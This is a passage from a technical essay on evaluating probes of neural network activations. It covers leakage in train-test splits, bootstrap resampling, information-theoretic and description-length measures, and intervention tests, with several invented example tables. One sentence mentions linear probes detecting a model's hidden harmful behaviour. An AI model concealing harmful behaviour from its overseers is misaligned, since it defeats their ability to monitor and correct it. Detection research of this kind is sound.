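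The protein data have about 26 mutations per protein, so randomly assigning 80% of the mutations to training would leave a typical test mutation with about 20 training mutations from the same protein. ching-goodfire avoided this overlap by keeping each family of similar proteins entirely in either the training or the test set. The 60-gene benchmark separated genes but, judging from its description, not families of related genes, so some leakage between similar genes was possible.

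In one project, AUROC on the easier validation split rose from 0.9452 to 0.9648 as the training data grew, but the test AUROC hardly changed. ching-goodfire attributes this to the validation data coming from the same pool of protein families as the training data, so that extra examples from those families raised the validation score. The validation sets also differed in size and composition, which could explain part of the rise. A gap between two probes on such validation scores could disappear on new families.

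*A Frozen Plant DNA Language Model for Computational Prioritization and Functional Annotation* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the AUROC of a covariance-based probe depended almost entirely on the evaluation. They trained the probe on activations from PlantCAD2, a plant DNA model, to find variants that affect fruit quality in melons. Since few variants have a proven effect, they labelled a variant positive if it lay within 20,000 bases of one that earlier studies had linked to a fruit trait.

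| Evaluation | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All variants, including some positives from training | 0.748 |
| Random hold-out of 1,204 variants | 0.588 |
| Separate chromosome and locus blocks | about 0.51 |

The confidence interval for the last score includes 0.5, so the probe may have learned nothing that applies to new parts of the genome. The middle score is slightly inflated, because it is the highest from 30 training epochs, measured on the same data used to choose the epoch.

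Sun and colleagues attribute the fall to linkage disequilibrium, the tendency of nearby variants to be inherited together. A more direct explanation may be that the model's input sequences overlap. Each input was up to 8,192 bases around a variant, taken from a single reference genome, so it didn't show which variants individual plants had inherited together. But two variants a few thousand bases apart have largely overlapping inputs and, because of the 20,000-base rule, usually the same label. A probe could therefore score well on a random split by recognising the region.

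They had no pooled baseline on the blocked split, so they do not claim that their approach beats simpler ones. The fall from 0.748 to 0.51 is evidence about leakage, not about covariance pooling, because a mean-pooled probe might have fallen just as far. If the larger probe recognises regions better, it would have had an advantage on a random split that a blocked split would remove.

Leakage can also push scores below chance. Konior and colleagues included FEVER-Symmetric, a set of 316 factual claims, most of which have a near-identical twin with the opposite label. For example, twins may differ only in the year something was founded. Five-fold cross-validation puts twins in different folds four times out of five. A probe trained on one twin will then tend to give the same, wrong label to the other.

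| AUC | All 316 claims | 228 with a twin | 88 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 0.425 | 0.357 | 0.601 |
| Matrix method | 0.509 | 0.445 | 0.662 |

The matrix method appears to lead by 0.084 on the full set. Its score combines a below-chance result on the twins with an above-chance result on the other claims, though Konior and colleagues, who had expected chance performance on this dataset, treat the score as correct behaviour. On those other claims, its lead of 0.061 was not statistically significant. Its lead on the twins mainly shows that it transfers labels between near-identical sentences less strongly. Keeping twins in the same fold would remove this effect for both methods.

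### The unit of resampling

Even with a fair split, the gap could be due to the particular examples in the test set. A bootstrap estimates how much the score depends on those examples by repeatedly drawing new test sets from the original one, with replacement, and recomputing the score each time. The middle 95% of the scores form the confidence interval. The method assumes that the units drawn are independent.

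A probe that works well on one mutation of a protein tends to work well on its others, so mutations are not independent. The larger protein dataset has 12,565 test mutations from 581 proteins in 494 families. When ching-goodfire resampled individual mutations, the average interval for the six probes was 0.0077 wide. Resampling whole proteins or whole families widened it to 0.0167, so the widening comes from similarity among mutations of the same protein rather than among related proteins.

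Interval width shrinks with the square root of the number of independent examples, so an interval 2.16 times as wide means that the test set provides only as much information as about 2,700 independent mutations. Sarfati and colleagues had the same problem, because their 2,960 GLM test forecasts covered only 296 questions, so they resampled questions instead of individual forecasts.

ching-goodfire concludes that two scores must differ by about 0.017 before the difference means anything. For two probes tested on the same mutations, this is too strict. A hard protein lowers both scores, so much of the uncertainty cancels when one subtracts them. The bootstrap should draw a set of families, score both probes on it, and record the difference. ching-goodfire did this for the 0.0028 gain from averaging two probes, and the interval ran from 0.0017 to 0.0038, well clear of zero.

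The written results don't include such an interval for the gap of 0.0506 between covariance and mean pooling. Scaling the width for 494 families to 60 genes gives a rough estimate of 0.0167 × √(494/60), or about 0.048. That is about 0.024 in either direction for a single score, and an interval for the difference between the probes would probably be narrower. The choice of genes alone therefore probably doesn't explain the gap. However many genes the test included, the interval would not account for differences in the probes' size, training or tuning.

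Konior and colleagues calculated significance from ten cross-validation evaluations, five folds with each of two seeds. These evaluations share most of their training data, and both seeds use the same sentences, so p-values that treat them as independent overstate the evidence.

### Which controls each study used

The table lists the controls each study describes for its pooling method. A dash means there was no mean-pooled score to compare with.

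| Study | Mean-pooled baseline | Size control | Random features or network | Random labels | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, NTv3 | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| ching-goodfire, 60 genes | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Blocked by gene |
| ching-goodfire, larger release | No | – | – | – | Blocked by protein family |
| Sarfati and colleagues | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Shuffled, near chance | Separate questions |
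| Konior and colleagues, matrix method | Yes | Shared classifier, unequal feature counts | Untrained network | Permuted, FEVER-Symmetric only | Random folds |
| Širca and colleagues, flattening | Yes | Repeated mean | Not reported | Not reported | Separate people |
| Sun and colleagues | No | – | – | – | Blocked by chromosome and locus |

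## When can the gap be credited to the representation?

Both probes take the same table X as input, so an accuracy gap can only show a difference between two summaries of X, not that one representation contains more information than another. Averaging may discard something the label depends on, or the mean may keep it in a form that a linear readout can't use. The examples and calculations below follow from the definitions unless a source is named.

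### Mutual information cannot rank the two summaries

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a label Y and a summary Z, it is

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(Y | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains once Z is known. A yes-or-no label with equally common classes has H(Y) = 1 bit.

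Applying a function g to Z can't increase its mutual information with the label Y, so I(Y; g(Z)) ≤ I(Y; Z). This is the data-processing inequality. The mean μ and the second moment C are functions of X, so neither can contain more information about the label than X does. The inequality doesn't rank μ against C, because neither is a function of the other.

In principle, representations usually can't be ranked by how much information they contain about the label, because they contain the same amount. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* observes that activations are lists of real numbers, so two different inputs will almost never produce exactly the same list. The activations therefore identify the input and contain exactly as much information about the label as the original sentence. The same reasoning applies to averages. Sequences A and B have identical means only because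 the example uses round numbers. The means of two real sequences would differ at least in some distant decimal place, and a lookup table could use that difference to return the right label for each.

Such a table would be useless on new sequences. The claim that averaging discards information should therefore mean, in practice, that no probe trained on a realistic number of examples can recover the information from the mean of a new sequence.

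### Should a probe be as strong as possible?

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. A probe's cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. In expectation on new data, this can't fall below H(Y | Z), so

I(Y; Z) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy.

A better probe gives a tighter lower bound on the information a representation contains about the label. Suppose the label has 1 bit of uncertainty, the mean-pooled linear probe has a cross-entropy of 0.70 bits, and the covariance-based probe has a cross-entropy of 0.55 bits. The mean then contains at least 0.30 bits about the label and the second moment at least 0.45. These are lower bounds, so they don't show that the second moment contains more. A neural network on the mean might reach a cross-entropy of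 0.50 bits, which would raise the bound for the mean to 0.50 bits.

Differences between such bounds can have the wrong sign. In the same paper, the estimated information about part-of-speech tags was lower for BERT than for fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, in six of eleven languages. The largest gap was 0.13 bits, in Turkish. In theory BERT's vectors can't contain less of this information, because they identify the word, so the estimates were lower because the tags were harder to learn from BERT.

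Hewitt and Liang argue instead that if a representation loses no information, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it, so we learn little about the representation from its success. In their experiments, a probe with one hidden layer often labelled singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. A linear probe made this mistake much less often. They suggest that the hidden-layer probe had combined separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun". A covariance-based probe also combines features, by multiplying them, so it could construct a combination that the model never formed.

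*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* replies that the network was more accurate overall, so a simple probe would mislead more often. A weak probe can also miss a property that the model encodes nonlinearly, as Hewitt and Liang acknowledge. Simplicity alone is also a poor criterion. Pimentel and colleagues found that if only the simplest probes count, a representation that only identifies each word beats BERT at part-of-speech tagging.

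Proponents of strong probes acknowledge a larger problem with their case. A perfect probe would measure how well the sentence determines the label and reveal nothing about the model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* therefore recommends that future work define "ease of extraction" more rigorously. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) later proposed a version of mutual information for an observer with limited knowledge, under which processing can add information.

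For the two pooled probes, whether to use a strong or a restricted probe depends on the claim. To show that averaging discards something, researchers need the strongest probe of the mean that the data allow, since a linear probe can fail even when the mean contains the information. They need a restricted probe to show that a property is easy to read from products of activations, because an unrestricted one could compute much of the property itself.

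### Usable information depends on the probe

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the probe's limits into the definition of information. They first choose a family V of permitted probes, such as all linear ones. H_V(Y | Z) is then the lowest expected cross-entropy that any probe in V can reach with Z as input, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without Z. The usable information is

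I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z).

If V contains every function, this equals mutual information. If V is smaller, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text but is far less useful to a reader who can't break the code. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representations that encode a label in a highly nonlinear form.

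Taking products before averaging can create usable information in this sense. The table applies the definition to three of the small examples from earlier sections, each with two equally common classes. All values are in bits.

| What the label depends on | Linear readout of μ | Any function of μ | Linear readout of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the motif and loop share a token | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether the two averages have the same sign | 0 | 1 | 1 |
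| Whether every activation has its sign reversed | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same gap between the linear readouts, and only the middle column distinguishes them. Averaging has discarded the information that the label depends on in the first row, whereas the mean retains all of it in the second.

Saying that the same family of linear readouts gets more usable information from C than from μ is equivalent to saying that a quadratic family gets more from X than a linear family does. Whether the gap is credited to the representation or the probe therefore depends partly on whether the multiplication counts as part of the summary or part of the probe. Counting the products as part of the summary is reasonable if L and R are fixed without using labels, but if L and R are trained on the labels, they belong to the probe.

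*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how a model encodes a property. One of its examples is an earlier proposal that squared distances between linearly transformed word vectors match distances in a sentence's syntax tree, which, like a covariance-based probe, is quadratic in the activations. On this view, a gap between the pooled probes is evidence that average products of activations describe the label better than average activations do.

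Hewitt and colleagues also extend usable information to measure what a representation adds to a baseline. They train one probe on the baseline joined to the representation and another on the baseline joined to zeros, then subtract the second score from the first. With μ as the baseline and C as the representation, this is the nested comparison described earlier. It can give different results from comparing two separate probes. For part-of-speech tags, ELMo's first and second layers had 0.20 and 0.16 bits more usable information than its word embeddings. When the probe also received the embeddings, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so the difference between the layers halved. For sentiment, where they used a mean-pooled linear probe, the gains hardly changed.

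The zeros don't equalise capacity, because weights on zeros have no effect, so μμᵀ is a better placeholder when comparing pooled probes.

Another limitation of usable information is that it assumes researchers have found the best probe in the family, regardless of how many examples that takes. Xu and colleagues bound the error of an estimate from N examples by two terms, one that shrinks as 1/√N and one that depends on how well the family can fit random labels. The covariance-based probe has a larger capacity, so its estimate is likely to be less certain than the mean-pooled probe's, but the definition includes no penalty for that capacity.

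### Description length charges for learning

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, do make such a deduction. They imagine that Alice has a set of sequences with labels, Bob has only the sequences, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe helps because labels it predicts confidently and correctly take few bits to send. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the bits needed to convey it count too.

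Their online code conveys the probe indirectly.

1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, a training procedure and a random seed.
2. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without compression, which takes log₂ K bits each for K classes.
3. Both train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block.
4. Both retrain on all labels sent so far, and they repeat the process until Bob has every label.

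If the blocks end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their sequences),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples and i runs from 1 to S − 1. A probe that needs many examples makes poor predictions for the early blocks, so it pays for its flexibility in bits.

The following cross-entropies, in bits per label, are invented. There are 16,000 sequences with balanced yes-or-no labels.

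| Training examples | Labels sent next | Mean-pooled linear probe | Covariance-based probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| **Total bits** | **16,000** | **11,520** | **10,030** |

The covariance-based probe has the shorter code by 1,490 bits, even with the extra bits from its slow start. Voita and Titov also estimate how much of the code describes the probe itself, by subtracting the cross-entropy of a probe trained on all the data from the total. If the final mean-pooled and covariance-based probes have cross-entropies of 0.66 and 0.40 bits per label, subtracting 10,560 and 6,400 bits for the 16,000 labels leaves 960 bits for the mean-pooled probe and 3,630 for the covariance-based one. With d = 2,560 and k = 64, the covariance-based probe would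 have about 130 times as many weights, but it takes only about four times as many bits to describe because weights that training barely uses add little to the code.

Code length corrected a misleading accuracy score in Voita and Titov's experiments. On ELMo's word embeddings, a network with two hidden layers was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the random tags had a code length of 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones. Across ten network sizes, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight cases, but their code length was never shorter.

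Voita and Titov also describe a variational code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly. It uses fewer bits for weights that can vary without harming the predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) presents the online and variational codes as the two standard methods for neural networks, and the two gave similar results in Voita and Titov's experiments. The variational code requires a prior, an assumption about which weights are likely before training, and Pimentel and colleagues warn that researchers can choose one that favours particular probes. The online code avoids this problem, so it is better for comparing probes with different architectures, although its result still depends on tuning.

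The amount of data can reverse the ranking. In the invented example, the mean-pooled probe has the shorter code after 4,000 labels (3,280 bits against 3,550), but the covariance-based probe's is slightly shorter after 8,000 (6,030 against 6,080). Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, criticise description length for this reason. They propose fixing a target loss and measuring how many examples a probe needs to reach it, or how much excess loss accumulates on the way. With a target of 0.75 bits, the mean-pooled probe needs 2,000 examples and the covariance-based probe needs 4,000. With a target of 0.60, the covariance-based probe needs 8,000, and the mean-pooled probe hasn't reached it by then. Researchers should therefore choose the target based on what the application needs, before they see the curves.

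If mutations from one protein appear in several blocks, a pooled probe can shorten the code by recognising the protein, so each new block should contain only new protein families. Code length also penalises overconfidence, which AUROC does not measure. Encoding the correct label takes 6.6 bits if the probe gives it a probability of 0.01, compared with 1.3 bits at 0.4. Correcting both probes' confidence on earlier blocks would prevent a difference in calibration from looking like a difference in information.

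### A common scale for accuracy and complexity

Description length combines accuracy and complexity into one number. Pimentel and colleagues instead plot accuracy against complexity, as described earlier, and summarise each Pareto frontier by its hypervolume, which here is the area under the frontier up to a fixed maximum complexity. For parsing English sentences, the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. Pimentel and colleagues advise showing the full curve as well, since two frontiers that cross can have the same area.

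The plot needs a measure of complexity that treats both probes alike. Pimentel and colleagues measure how well a probe can fit shuffled labels. For linear probes, they also use the rank of the weight matrix and its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. Rank counts how many independent directions a probe uses, and the nuclear norm also depends on how strongly it uses them.

Both measures extend to the pooled probes if a constant 1 is appended to every activation vector, as in the nested comparison. Each probe's token score is then a quadratic form with a symmetric (d + 1) × (d + 1) matrix. For the mean-pooled linear probe, this matrix is zero except for w/2 in the last row and column and b in the corner. Its rank is 2, and its nuclear norm is √(‖w‖² + b²). For a covariance-based probe with k = 64 and no matrix square root, the rank can be as high as 129. Varying a penalty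 on the nuclear norm would give a continuous range of probes from simple to complex, with the mean-pooled linear probe among the simple ones. The activations should be standardised first, because the norm depends on their scale.

### What each claim requires

Researchers often claim more about a gap than their comparison supports. The table lists claims roughly from weakest to strongest. All of them assume that both probes received comparable tuning and that the result holds across random seeds.

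| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The covariance-based probe is a better detector | It scores higher on new groups of the kind it will meet in use, and the interval for the difference excludes zero |
| The mean contains the information in a nonlinear form | A nonlinear probe of μ closes the gap |
| Averaging discards something the label depends on | The strongest available probes of μ still score lower |
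| Covariance between dimensions matters | The score falls after retraining on the expected permuted matrix |
| The model learned to encode the property this way | That fall is much larger on the trained network than on a reinitialised one |
| The model uses the co-occurrence | Separating the features inside the model changes its later computation |

The 0.0506 gap that ching-goodfire reported came from a test on new genes, so it supports the first claim for data of that kind. It doesn't distinguish between the claims below the first.

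In an invented example, a study of harmful protein mutations runs all the controls except the last. The covariance-based probe also receives μ. Every score is an AUROC, and resampling protein families gives each difference between scores an interval of about ±0.01.

| Step | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both probes, random split | 0.84 and 0.96 |
| 2 | Both probes, split blocked by protein family | 0.80 and 0.90 |
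| 3 | Mean-pooled linear probe with better scaling and a wider search | 0.82 |
| 4 | Hidden layer on the mean, with as many weights as the covariance-based probe | 0.84 |
| 5 | Covariance-based probe retrained with every token replaced by μ | 0.84 |
| 6 | Covariance-based probe retrained on the expected permuted matrix | 0.87 |
| 7 | Random products in place of learned ones | 0.86 |
| 8 | Covariance-based probe with k reduced until it fits random labels no better than the probe in step 4 | 0.89 |
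| 9 | Reinitialised network, permuted matrix and then C | 0.66 and 0.67 |

The gap of 0.12 in step 1 includes any benefit from recognising related proteins, so the gap to explain is the 0.10 in step 2. Training the linear probe better removes 0.02 of it, and using a nonlinear function of the mean removes another 0.02. Two very different probes give that second figure, so a stronger probe of the mean is less likely to do much better, though it still could.

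The remaining 0.06 depends on variation within the sequence, so these results support the claim that averaging discards information. Half of it remains with the permuted matrix, which preserves the variance of each dimension. The other 0.03 depends on covariance between dimensions. This split depends on the choice of axes and the order of the steps, as in the earlier nested tests.

Capacity is a poor explanation for the 0.06 gap, because the reduced probe in step 8 still scores 0.05 above the hidden layer. In step 7, random products recover a third of the gap. The rest may require learned projections, or just better random ones.

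Covariance between activation dimensions adds about 0.03 to the AUROC on new protein families in the trained model, but only 0.01 in the reinitialised network, which is within the margin of error. Training therefore seems to account for most of the gain. A careful report would give the gain as about 0.03 and say that it appears mainly in the trained model. Crediting covariance with the original 0.10 would overstate its contribution more than threefold.

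A different result in one row could change the conclusion. If the probe in step 5 had scored 0.90, the mean alone would be enough to close the whole gap, and there would be no evidence that averaging had discarded anything. If step 9 had given 0.64 and 0.67, the covariance would still help the probe, but the gain could come from structure in the protein sequences that even an untrained network passes along.

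### Decoding a property does not show that the model uses it

These controls test what a probe can decode. *Understanding AI from the Inside* stresses that later layers may never read the information a probe finds, which might be left over from earlier processing. This doesn't matter for a detector, because its value doesn't depend on how the model produces the behaviour it detects. The survey describes simple linear probes that identified a model's hidden harmful behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. To support a claim about how the model works, researchers have to change the activations and observe what the model does next.

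One established method is amnesic probing, which removes a property's direction w from an activation vector h:

new h = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

If removing a direction from the representation makes the model do worse on a task, the removed information probably mattered. This test doesn't work well for co-occurrence, which isn't a direction. Removing the motif direction would delete the motif, so the output could change just because the model uses motifs, whether or not it uses co-occurrence.

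A suitable intervention would change which tokens have both features while leaving the amount of each feature the same. Let u be a motif direction of length 1 and v a loop direction perpendicular to it, both found by separate probes. Choose a permutation π of the tokens and set

new xₜ = xₜ + (u·x_π(t) − u·xₜ) u.

This moves the motif values between tokens and leaves everything perpendicular to u in place. The mean and the variances along u and v don't change. In sequence A, swapping the two tokens' motif values turns (1, 1) and (0, 0) into (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are the tokens of sequence B in reverse order. The remaining layers then run on the altered activations. If the model uses the co-occurrence, its output should shift towards what it produces for real sequences like B.

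The output might also change just because the edit disturbed the model. A good control applies the same permutation to the motif and loop values. This disturbs the activations at least as much but keeps each motif value paired with its loop value. Only an effect clearly larger than the control's would be evidence that the pairing matters. The reverse experiment, bringing the motif and loop together in sequence B, would test whether co-occurrence is enough to produce the output expected for A.

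A positive result could show that later layers respond to the product of two features at the same token, which is the quantity the covariance-based probe averages. It wouldn't show that the model computes the second moment, because the average over the sequence is part of the probe and the model may have no equivalent.

A negative result is harder to interpret because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, a model can store the same information in several places, so removing one copy may not change its behaviour. For example, an earlier layer might already have recorded "motif inside a loop" at another token. Repeating the edit at several layers would help to rule this out. The directions should stay fixed, because learning a new intervention for each layer would bring back the problem of probe capacity. The survey cites evidence that a sufficiently flexible mapping can make even a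 randomly initialised network appear to implement a chosen mechanism.
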